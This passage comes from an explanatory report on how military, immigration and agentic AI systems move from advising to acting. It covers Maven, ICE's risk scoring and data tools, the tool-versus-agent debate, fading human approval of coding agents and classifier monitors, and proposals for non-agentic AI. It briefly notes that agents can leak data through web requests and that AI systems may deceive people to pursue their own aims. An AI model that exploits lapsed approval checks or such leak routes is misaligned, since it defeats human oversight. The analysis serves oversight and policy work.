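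Anthropic refused. In response, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, which required military contractors to remove Claude from products they used in Pentagon work. Governments had previously kept the label for foreign adversaries, according to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed results by the spring.

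Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, conceded that relying on one company had made Claude hard to replace, and promised not to rely on a single company again. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic kept its two bans, and by May, Klare reported, the military had barred the company and recruited others in its place. In June the government disclosed in a legal brief that Maven was using the Grok model, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*.

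The ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have stopped Maven's work in Iran, because it allowed Claude to summarise intelligence or help rank targets as long as a person ordered each strike. The company's contract and the Pentagon's directive both applied only to the final decision to strike, so neither limited how much of the preceding work software could do.

Maven moved towards action mainly through new connections, first to more sensors and then to the systems that assign weapons. Users' habit of accepting its advice may also have contributed to the Minab strike, but the evidence for that is still unpublished. Work started the programme in 2017, military officers and Palantir extended it, and Feinberg made it permanent in 2026. Congress funded Maven throughout and may have learned more in closed briefings, but no law required the Pentagon to report that the software had begun proposing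 targets. The public learned of Maven's part in the Barisha strike more than six years later, from a book. Within two weeks of the Minab strike, almost nine years after Work's memo, members of Congress asked whether Maven had chosen the school. Nine months later, the Pentagon had still not published an answer.

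## US immigration enforcement: from risk scores and monitoring to arrests

Palantir, the main contractor for Maven, also supplies Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that arrests and deports people inside the United States. Although ICE could always make arrests, its own software and the software it accesses through other agencies came to have much more influence over whom officers arrest and how long they hold them.

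### A risk score that stopped recommending release

When ICE arrests someone it is not legally required to detain, an officer decides whether to hold that person while the deportation case continues. In 2012 ICE began testing the Risk Classification Assessment, a program meant to base this decision on danger and flight risk. Officers nationwide were using it by early 2013, and it guided 350,000 to 450,000 decisions a year, according to *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020).

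The officer first records any special vulnerability, such as pregnancy or serious illness, and the software checks whether the law requires detention. It then adds up points for criminal history to rate the person's risk to public safety as low, medium or high. It uses a second set of points, based largely on an interview, to rate flight risk. In the original version, the software combined the two ratings into one of four recommendations: release, detain with the option of paying a bond, detain without bond, or let a supervisor decide. The officer could disagree but had to give reasons, and a supervisor made the final decision.

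ICE soon began changing the scoring. In January 2014 headquarters told field offices that new settings would bring the software closer to officers' existing decisions, so that supervisors would override it less often. ICE raised the severity of drug possession and lowered the number of points that made someone a medium risk. Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE did this because people rated low risk had gone on to commit crimes. ICE changed the software to match the decisions of supervisors, who had already been detaining people rated low risk.

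In February 2015 the software stopped recommending bond for anyone. ICE also rebuilt the flight score around the Obama administration's deportation priorities, which included people who had entered after 1 January 2014. Suppose a woman with no criminal record entered without permission in March 2014. She now has a lawyer, a settled home and a child who is a US citizen. Nothing else in her history affects her score.

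| | Original rules | February 2015 rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lives with close family | −1 | −1 |
| Same address for six months | −1 | −1 |
| Child is a US citizen | −2 | −1 |
| Has a lawyer | −1 | 0 |
| Entered after 1 January 2014 | 0 | +14 |
| Total | −5 | +11 |
| Flight risk | Low | High |
| Recommendation | Release | Supervisor to determine |

Her circumstances are the same under both sets of rules. A recent entry date may help predict flight risk, since newcomers usually have fewer ties, but the new rules gave it more weight than all her actual ties combined.

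On 5 June 2017, under President Trump, ICE removed the recommendation to release from its risk assessment software. DHS said it made the change to match an executive order calling for an end to "catch and release", according to the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. ICE also made the software refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, so the software began recommending detention in more than nine of ten cases.

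### What officers did with the new advice

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and just after that date. The share of people ICE released, with or without bond, fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent. Before the change, officers had overridden well over half of the recommendations to release but almost none of the recommendations to detain. Afterwards, they disagreed with recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release.

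*Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020), a statement for a lawsuit, also analysed about 20,000 decisions by ICE's New York office. The table shows the share of people the office detained without bond.

| Year | All cases | Low risk on both scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 60% | 44% |
| 2014 | 60% | 35% |
| 2015 | 92% | 76% |
| 2016 | 94% | 58% |
| 2017 | 97% | 85% |
| 2018 | 99% | 97% |
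| 2019, to September | 98% | 96% |

The largest overall increase in detention came in 2015, under Obama, when the software stopped recommending bond. The office also handled about half as many cases that year, so it may have been arresting different kinds of people. Among low-risk people, detention rose again after the 2017 change.

The software does not explain all of this. In 2018 it recommended detaining only 19 of the 163 New Yorkers it rated low risk on both scores. It referred the other 144 to supervisors, and ICE detained at least 139 of them. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* also found that officers began departing from the software's recommendations in February 2017, four months before ICE changed the settings. Officers were probably responding to the new president's policy as well as to the software. But that policy does not easily explain why releases fell suddenly on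 the day the settings changed, so the new settings seem to have had their own effect.

### Six years of requests for the scoring rules

DHS had promoted the tool to Congress as a way to make detention more rational and transparent. Its inspector general reviewed the tool in 2015, and Vice reports that in the first year the tool gave no recommendation in nearly 20 percent of cases and officers overrode nearly 22 percent of its decisions. The review did not tell the public how the scoring worked. When Evans, Koulish and others requested the scoring rules in 2014, DHS said it had no such records. They sued, and signed a settlement the day before Trump took office in 2017. Counting from Koulish's first requests in 2011, the effort took more than six years.

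Reuters reported in June 2018 that ICE had removed the release recommendation about a year earlier. The New York branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained the local figures through a records request and sued in 2020. In its complaint, the ACLU said that when the software recommended detention, the New York office "effectively treats that recommendation as binding". A judge ordered the office to consider release in each case, and the two sides settled in 2022. ICE said it had never had a "No-Release Policy", according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022).

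The settlement changed little. Newsday reported that Judge Alvin Hellerstein found in summer 2025 that ICE was breaching it. Since March 2022 the New York office had released 0.8 percent of people and set a bond for 0.4 percent. Most of that period fell under President Biden, so the practice of detaining almost everyone without bond had continued after the administration that removed the release recommendation left office. Hellerstein ordered a compliance plan and extended court monitoring by a day for every day that ICE failed to comply, according to the Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

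By then the risk score mattered much less. In a July 2025 memo, ICE said that a law requiring detention of "applicants for admission" also covered people who had entered without permission, even if they had lived in the country for years. These people could no longer ask an immigration judge for bond. The Deportation Data Project found that among people with no convictions or earlier removal orders, the share released within 60 days fell from 35 percent in Biden's last six months to 7 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Non-Detained Docket (NDD)* (2026) counted 66,978 people in detention on 9 April 2026.

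The government's main argument for detention is that it ensures people attend hearings and leave if they lose. The Congressional Research Service estimates that 1.6 million people outside detention have final removal orders, though the government can't deport some of them because they have legal protection or their countries won't take them. Evans and Koulish cite studies showing that most immigrants do attend their hearings. By January 2026 hundreds of judges had rejected the no-bond policy, according to a Politico report cited in a letter from members of Congress (Office of Rep. Jayapal, 2026). The Supreme Court agreed on 1 October to decide whether the policy is lawful (CBS News, *Supreme Court to hear dispute over Trump's mandatory detention policy*, 2026).

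### Reading posts and revoking visas

On 6 March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was starting a programme called "Catch and Revoke" with DHS and the Justice Department. The programme would use AI to review student visa holders' social media accounts for sympathy with Hamas after its October 2023 attack on Israel. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, officials would also check government databases, news reports and lawsuits by Jewish students for people arrested at protests. The State Department would then revoke visas, and ICE could arrest their former holders.

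It is unclear how much of this work AI did. At a trial in July 2025, an ICE intelligence official testified that analysts had reviewed more than 5,000 names, many of them from Canary Mission, a website that profiles critics of Israel. They wrote reports on 100 to 200 people. GBH (2025) reported that John Armstrong, a senior State Department official, acknowledged a role in the revocations and testified that they rested on longstanding immigration law. The trial showed people passing reports to each other and produced no clear evidence that software chose the best-known targets. In a separate lawsuit, the EFF (2026) alleges that the government uses AI and other automated tools to monitor the views of foreigners lawfully in the country.

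A simpler database check affected far more students. In spring 2025 officials compared about 1.3 million foreign students' names with a federal crime database and found about 6,400 matches. A match could come from a dismissed charge or a minor traffic case. Thousands of students then lost their legal status or visas without notice, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Student Deportation Policy Ruled Unconstitutional* describes. ICE restored the students' records that April after many had won court orders. By August the State Department said it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas that year, about 4,000 of them over crimes and 200 to 300 over support for terrorism.

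The government told the court that it had no policy of revoking visas for protected speech. Judge William Young ruled on 30 September 2025 that it did, and that the policy violated the First Amendment. The State Department replied that it would continue to revoke the visas of people who endangered Americans, according to JNS's *DHS*.

Young's order of 22 January 2026 declared the policy unlawful but gave individual protection only to members of the groups that had sued, such as the American Association of University Professors. If the government takes immigration action against one of them, the court will presume the action is retaliation for speech unless the government presents clear evidence otherwise, according to AIP's *International students and freedom of speech, 2*. The professors' lawyers have since filed a cross-appeal. In a separate case brought by Stanford's student newspaper,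 Judge Noël Wise ruled that the policies were also too vague for foreigners to know what speech could get them deported, according to Higher Ed Dive.

These rulings limit how the government may use what it finds but leave the monitoring largely alone. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) reported that ICE had asked contractors to watch nine platforms and then hired Amivero on an order worth up to $8.19 million. Tang's *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (2026) reported that in October ICE also cancelled a competition for the system that tracks visa screening and moved the system to Palantir's software. Procurement papers disclose both changes but do not show how a post or a database match leads to a decision.

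### From a health record to an address on a map

In 2025 ICE gave Palantir a $30 million contract through 2027 for a platform called ImmigrationOS. The American Immigration Council's *ICE to Use ImmigrationOS by Palantir* says one of the platform's three main parts helps ICE decide whom to pursue first. ICE also uses a related Palantir tool, ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement). 404 Media's *ELITE* described the tool in January 2026, using internal ICE material and an official's sworn testimony.

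An ordinary government record can become a lead in four steps.

1. A person gives an address to an agency, for example when enrolling in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.
2. ELITE combines that address with data from other government databases and calculates a "confidence score" for whether the person lives there now.
3. The person appears on a map. An officer can open a file with the person's photo, date of birth and immigration number.
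4. Officers choose a person or an area, and a team goes there to make arrests.

404 Media reported that ICE uses the map to find places where many people it might detain could live. Suppose one house has a single target with a 90 percent confidence score, while a block of flats has 20 targets with scores of 30 percent each. If the scores are accurate, a team would expect to find 0.9 targets at the house and six in the block. A team that wants more arrests would choose the block, even though the wanted person won't be at 14 of the 20 addresses and someone else will often answer the door.

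Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* argues that this use of probability is hard to reconcile with the law on warrants and probable cause, which requires evidence about a particular person or place. The score does not authorise an arrest, and officers have always worked from imperfect addresses. But a map that makes many weak leads useful together encourages officers to question people about whom they have no evidence.

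Such a system is hard to keep within its limits, as the Medicaid data shows. More than 20 Democratic state attorneys general sued in 2025 over the agreement to share the data with ICE. According to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*, the attorneys general revealed in a July 2026 court filing that Medicaid officials had improperly sent ICE data on millions of people that January, and that ICE had passed it to Palantir. Palantir says the dataset has since been purged. ICE never published a privacy assessment for ELITE, although the law requires one, and it gave new employees access to restricted information before they had passed background checks (Loftus 2026, *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*). DHS published its plan to block network traffic in the same kind of assessment, so without one for ELITE, the public lost one of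 the few documents that might have described the tool in advance.

### Face recognition on the street

404 Media reported in June 2025, based on leaked emails, that ICE had a phone app called Mobile Fortify for identifying people by their faces. An officer photographs someone, and the app searches government databases for a match. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) found that these databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images and that officers had used the app on American protesters as well as suspected immigrants. ICE said in an internal privacy document, quoted by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, that people cannot refuse a scan and that it keeps the photos for 15 years, even when the app finds no match.

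DHS defends the app as a lawful and accurate way to verify identity and immigration status. Checking a face can also protect a citizen or legal resident who isn't carrying papers, if officers treat the result as one piece of evidence. Under the most recent publicly available DHS policy, a face match may not be the "sole basis" for enforcement, according to a coalition letter published by EPIC (2025).

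Practice may be different. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that a match in the app is a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, even a birth certificate, in favour of the app. The ACLU of Maine called this extremely irresponsible if true. Thompson's account is second-hand, and no published figures show how often officers have rejected a match.

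A rule against relying on a match alone matters more when the database is this large. If the software wrongly matched two different faces once in every 100 million comparisons, a search of 1.2 billion images would produce about 12 false matches. ICE could require a closer resemblance, but the app would then miss more of the people who are in the database. Human review would be most useful when someone produces a birth certificate that shows the match is wrong, but it can't correct the error if the officer can't set the match aside.

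### Licence plates recorded for other crimes

Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars and record their number plates. Police use them to find stolen cars and missing people. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported in May 2025 that Flock had cameras in more than 5,000 communities, and that local officers were searching the network on behalf of ICE, which had no contract with the company. Activists discovered these searches by asking an Illinois police department for its search logs. Because the network is national, the logs also showed searches by other forces, including several in Texas.

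A town can promise not to help ICE and still supply it with data. Virginia police forces said they would not use their cameras for immigration enforcement, but agencies with access to the state's network ran nearly 3,000 immigration-related searches in 12 months, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The true number could be higher, because S.T.O.P., a New York group, found in August 2026 that some officers had apparently used vague reasons to hide immigration searches or given no reason.

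ICE can also get alerts without asking an officer to run a search. When a car passes a camera, the system compares its plate with "hotlists" of wanted vehicles, many of them from the FBI. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) reported that one of these lists targets immigrants for ICE. If a police department accepts that list, its cameras help ICE look for immigrants, perhaps without anyone in the department having decided that they should.

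Supporters can point out that much of this cooperation is open and legal. ICE has agreements with police in more than 2,300 jurisdictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026). These agreements make Flock's refusal to contract with ICE less important, because a local officer can run the search instead. Flock says its customers control their data and that it has changed its system to comply with state limits, 404 Media reported. Some cities have dropped the cameras, as Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) describes. Since August 2026, New York State has banned formal and informal police cooperation with ICE, though it can enforce the ban only against searches it can see.

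### What Congress did with the money

Congress funds detention, so it could have required ICE to explain how it chose whom to hold. Instead, for years it pushed for more detention. From 2009 to 2017 its budgets required ICE to maintain a minimum number of detention beds, most recently 34,000. The law did not require ICE to fill them, but empty beds would have been hard to justify. A later budget deal funded about 45,000 beds. DHS could also move money into detention from other programmes. An internal document released by Senator Jeff Merkley showed that it moved about $200 million in 2018.

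In 2025 Congress gave ICE $75 billion in new funding, a figure discussed in the Lawfare podcast episode *What To Expect on the Immigration Front* (2026). That is about 25 times the $3 billion a year that detention cost when Evans and Koulish wrote. Much of the money could be spent over several years, which weakened the leverage Congress usually has through the annual budget. The LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, argues that opponents should try to shrink ICE's budget because the agency has defied the courts. The majority in Congress wanted more arrests and detention, so in that respect its vote was not an oversight failure. But members could vote for more enforcement without learning how the software rated people or what an address score meant.

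Members in the minority mostly wrote letters. In November 2026 a group of House Democrats asked 12 technology companies how DHS uses their products, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Group of House Dems Demand Answers From Tech Companies*. Their decision to ask suppliers suggests they had learned little from the department. Another ICE risk program counted intensive supervision as a sign of higher risk, which could then justify more supervision, Lawfare reported. A committee would need to see the scoring rules, not just spending totals, to notice a loop like that.

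The detention tool came to influence custody mainly because officers habitually accepted its advice, after ICE had changed that advice. Visa monitoring and license plate searches passed information to officials who could act on it. ELITE and the plate hotlist added technical connections, and treating a face match as definitive removes the human check. Officials at ICE, DHS and the State Department made most of these decisions, while local police opened their camera networks. Congress learned of these decisions largely from reporters, lawsuits and records requests. The removal of the release recommendation became public after about a year, and the full scoring rules became public about eight years after the first trials. The 2025 changes became public within months, but Congress still lacks a full account of how ICE uses the tools.

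## From chat assistants to software agents

Procurement papers revealed some of ICE's new tools because the agency had to buy them. An office that already has an AI chat assistant may not have to buy anything to give it the power to act. A chat assistant uses a language model to answer questions and draft text, while a software agent uses the same kind of model to run commands, change files or send messages. Long before either product was common, people argued about whether AI could stay limited to giving advice.

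### The argument over tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a well-known case for advisory AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He thought the institute, a charity worried about superhuman AI, had overlooked a safer design. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driver free to ignore it.

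Karnofsky described two AI designs, a "tool" and an "agent". Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. The tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, they can always have the system explain its result instead of acting on it. Karnofsky argued that a tool would have no aims of its own and therefore no reason to deceive anyone. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, since nearly all software did.

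He did allow for developers to give a tool some freedom. For example, they could let it collect more data by itself, and skip particular steps of human review once they had seen the process work as intended. This is a cautious way to remove the human check because it depends on testing first.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outcompete tool AIs, partly because people are slow. If software takes nine minutes to prepare a piece of work and a person takes one minute to check it, removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If better software cuts the nine minutes to one, removing the person saves half, because the check still takes a minute.

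People may also stop contributing much. In "advanced chess", where people played with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the computer to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, players left most of the play to the computer but still helped win games by choosing well among its suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick.

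Gwern also argued that acting helps a system learn. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern added that an agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool. Gwern concedes that this holds only if the agent can learn when not to act. The argument also doesn't cover safety, which was Karnofsky's reason for preferring tools. Karnofsky had already considered the objection that people would build agents to get ahead of rivals, and answered that security measures would be needed to stop them.

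ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, could only exchange text with its users. It was useful across a very wide range of subjects without taking actions, which supports Karnofsky's view. But OpenAI began connecting it to outside services within months, and in February 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. According to a 2026 analysis by Anthropic, the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

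Gwern's economic argument has therefore held up well. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a critic of the trend, called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible" (Fortune, 2026). Karnofsky was right that programmers could separate calculating from acting. Most agents keep the two separate, so programmers can add the acting step as easily as they can leave it out.

### How text becomes a command

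*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual agent design as a model that produces text and a separate program that turns some of that text into actions.

1. The surrounding program gives the model a list of tools, such as one that opens a case file and one that sends a letter, and the format for requesting each.
2. The model outputs a request in that format. For a letter, this might be the name of the tool, a case number and the text to send.
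3. The program checks its permission settings. It then runs the command, refuses it or asks a person.
4. The program adds the result to the text that the model receives, and the model produces its next output, which may be another tool call.

If nobody has connected the letter tool, the same request only appears as text on a screen. The same model can therefore give advice in one office and take actions in another. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* also notes that a model may behave reliably or become surprisingly unstable depending on the program around it, so testing the model alone can't show how the whole system will behave.

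Permission settings often distinguish between reading and writing. Mboizi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* that Claude Code could generally read files freely but might ask before changing or moving them. Read access is safer but can still cause harm. For example, an assistant that can open web pages can leak information by including it in the address it requests.

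### One credential and one setting

Suppose a benefits office has an assistant that reads case files and drafts notices telling people that their payments will fall. A caseworker checks each draft and sends it from the office's mail system. Copying drafts into that system is tedious, so an administrator gives the assistant a credential that lets it send mail. At first the assistant asks a caseworker to approve each notice. A few months later the administrator sees that caseworkers approve nearly all of them and removes the approval step.

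| | When it only drafts | When it sends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | Current version | Same |
| Supplier's contract | Yearly subscription | Same |
| Stated purpose | Help staff to prepare notices | Same |
| Files it can read | Case files | Same |
| Credential for the mail system | None | Permission to send |
| Approval setting | Caseworker sends each notice | No approval needed |
| What happens to a wrong draft | A caseworker may correct it | The claimant receives it |

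The credential adds a technical connection, and the setting removes the human check. The administrator in this example could make both changes in a few minutes, whereas Australia's government took its plan to remove staff review from Robodebt through Cabinet and a budget.

### How approval fades in use

Claude Code's original default required approval for every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), but users could turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people who had reached 750 sessions.

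Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That conclusion is reasonable, and watching may be a better use of their attention. But it only works if they are watching and can stop an action, such as sending an email, before it takes effect. They also have to watch for longer during the longest turns, about one in a thousand, which grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

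Anthropic examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. Some human involvement appeared in 73 percent of them. This is an upper limit, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The share fell from 87 percent on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on highly complex ones. Only 0.8 percent of the actions, or about 8,000, looked irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test the results, so the figures are a weak guide to agent use in a benefits office.

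In August 2026 Anthropic replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts with an automatic check. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97 percent of the prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with them switched off. The same users rejected 39 percent of Claude's proposed plans, so they were willing to disagree when asked about a whole piece of work.

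Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers to find out whether people noticed unsafe commands among the many safe ones. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

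The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. Anthropic also benefits when its agent runs without interruption. But the low stakes don't easily explain why people became less careful as a session went on, since the stakes didn't change. The result fits the mammogram experiment, in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions after a run of correct ones.

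Under the new default, which Anthropic calls auto mode, a classifier examines each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Administrators can set the mode for a whole organisation, as Garner Health did for its 550 employees. Vorwerck (2026) writes in *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes "the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel, which is very close to what Gwern predicted.

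Removing a human check that catches one dangerous command in seven may well make the system safer. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because different kinds of users may have chosen each mode. The classifier's success with dangerous commands may not carry over to other errors. It would probably classify a benefits notice based on a misread case file as an ordinary email that the office had authorised.

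People can hand over decisions even to an assistant with no tools. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's consumer site, Claude.ai, from one week in December 2025. Among other things, it looked for people who delegated personal decisions or actions that depended on their own values. Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About 270 conversations (0.018 percent) showed signs that someone had acted against their own values as a result. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude, then immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

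The true rate is probably higher, because the method could detect regret only when people expressed it in the same conversation. The problems the study looked for also included distorted beliefs and handing over moral judgements. Moderate or severe potential for these problems appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1 percent of those on software development. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, this potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine. Users gave the conversations that showed it better ratings than average.

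In these cases the person still pressed "send", so Claude remained an advisory system. The messages went out because people habitually accepted its advice, and the software's permissions did not change. The study covers private individuals, but officials who must get through a hundred files may have stronger reasons to copy a draft unchanged.

### When an output becomes an intervention

In *From Recommender to Actor*, Rashid (2026) tries to define when a model's output stops being information and becomes an intervention. The article concerns systems that look up documents before answering and can then call other software. Rashid argues that such systems join retrieval, reasoning and action so closely that responsibility becomes hard to assign. If an agent sends the wrong letter, the fault could lie with the user, the developer, the organisation or whoever connected the mail system.

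Rashid proposes four criteria and explains them as questions in *When the Machine Starts to Act*, a shorter account of the article. They apply to the benefits notice as follows.

| Criterion | Question | The benefits notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal efficacy | Can the system change something outside itself? | Yes, it sends a letter |
| Autonomy | Does it choose the means? | Partly, if it writes the text but staff pick the case |
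| Irreversibility | Would the effects be hard to undo? | Partly, since a correction may come too late for the rent |
| Moral salience | Does the action matter for people, rights or institutions? | Yes |

The criteria are more useful for deciding how closely to control a system than for testing whether it acts. Robodebt followed a fixed formula and made no choices, yet it issued hundreds of thousands of debts. EINSTEIN's blocker also had little autonomy, because people had approved its list of threats in advance. Causal efficacy alone is enough to separate acting from advising, and the other three criteria help show how much harm an error could do.

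Rashid recommends three safeguards. *Traceability* means someone can reconstruct what the user asked, what the system looked up, which tool and permission it used, and what changed. *Reversibility* means leaving a chance to stop or correct an action. For example, the benefits office could hold each notice for a day before sending it. *Containment* means limiting what the system may do, for instance by letting it send reminders but not notices that cut a payment.

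### Proposals for AI that doesn't act

Bengio wants to keep the most capable models from becoming agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out his proposal for a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. His nonprofit, LawZero, is developing it. In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue that agency depends on what a system can do, how far it pursues goals, and how intelligent it is. They would limit the first two and increase intelligence.

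LawZero and Bengio are mainly concerned about AI that deceives people in pursuit of its own aims. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) warns that systems trained to imitate people and achieve results may acquire goals their designers never intended. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, 2026) argues that the constraints that keep a predictor accurate would also penalize coordinated deception.

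A Scientist AI could also supervise agents. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes a system without memory that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm. Surrounding software could then block the action if the probability was too high. Blocking a harmful action is usually good, but a guardrail that does this is no longer a monitoring-only system, because it turns the estimate into a decision.

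The most common practical objection is that "the world wants agents", as Wiblin says in his introduction to an interview with Bengio. Bengio has extended the design in response and believes developers could turn the honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice. They also doubt that it will be ready in time, because the leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match.

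*From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a question-answering system that interacts with a lasting world is already an agent, one whose actions consist of text. Gwern made a similar point about Google Maps, since drivers who follow its directions change the traffic. This is true, but it stretches "agent" to cover every adviser people listen to. A driver can ignore the directions, whereas the claimant in the benefits example has no chance to stop the notice.

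Bengio's proposal is limited as a safeguard against drift mainly because it concerns only the model. His 2026 paper accepts that its guarantees do not prevent people from using the predictor as part of an agent. If an honest model with no goals were connected to the benefits office's mail system, it would still send notices. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, however capable it is. Anthropic similarly treats autonomy as depending on the model, the user and the product in each deployment. An overseer who knows only which model an agency uses therefore doesn't know whether the agency's system can act.

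### The record that a permission change leaves

The benefits office changed its assistant without a new law or a purchase, so there was no vote, contract or payment to trace. It could also argue, as DHS did about blocking network traffic, that the change involved no new category of personal information. The only evidence may be an entry for the new credential in the mail system's log and another in the assistant's settings. An auditor could find both entries, but would have to know to look for them.

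The supplier may not know either. Anthropic says it can't reliably link separate requests from a customer's software into one session, and may not see a later human review. A supplier can also change a default setting itself. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it would email the administrators of large organisations before auto mode became their default. If a public body uses the product, that email might be the only notice anyone there receives.

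The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Organisations must also tell people when a listed system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

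The Act might still not cover the change in the benefits office. It exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, as long as they do not profile people. A supplier might reasonably claim that exemption for an assistant that only drafts, and nobody may review the claim when an administrator adds the credential. Regulators can ask for logs, but the Act doesn't require anyone to send them to a parliament. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short compared with the time legislatures have taken to investigate. Australia's Parliament, for example, waited more than eight years for a full account of the legal advice on Robodebt.

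Anthropic argues that governments should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. Its experiment supports that view, but it also has a commercial interest in avoiding such a requirement. A logging rule doesn't require anyone to stay alert through hundreds of prompts, but someone has to read the logs, and the logs have to record changes in permissions as well as the actions that follow.

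Chat assistants became agents mainly through new technical connections, which AI companies chose to build and their customers chose which to switch on. Habitual approval weakened the human check, and companies and users then removed much of it. Legislatures could learn of the products as soon as the companies announced them, beginning within months of ChatGPT's launch. But a public body may give its assistant write access without announcing it, so nobody can say how often this has happened or how many years legislatures will take to find out.

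## Disclosure laws meant to reveal new uses

An office that gives its AI assistant permission to send letters does not have to tell anyone unless a law requires it. Congress, California, Seattle and New York City have passed laws that make public bodies disclose new technology. The results show how much a legislature can learn while a system is still changing, although lawmakers did not write these laws specifically to catch drift.

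| Law | What officials must disclose | When | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal AI inventories (2020 order, 2022 statute, 2025 memo) | Each use of AI, its purpose and its outputs | Once a year | The White House budget office, then the public |
| Seattle's surveillance ordinance (2017) | An impact report on each surveillance technology | Before buying or using it | The city council, which must approve |
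| New York City's POST Act (2020) | A policy for each police surveillance technology | 90 days before using it | The public, the mayor and the council, with no approval needed |
| California's military equipment law (2021) | A policy listing the equipment and its permitted uses | Before buying or using it, then every year | The city council or similar body, which must approve |

### What the federal inventories ask

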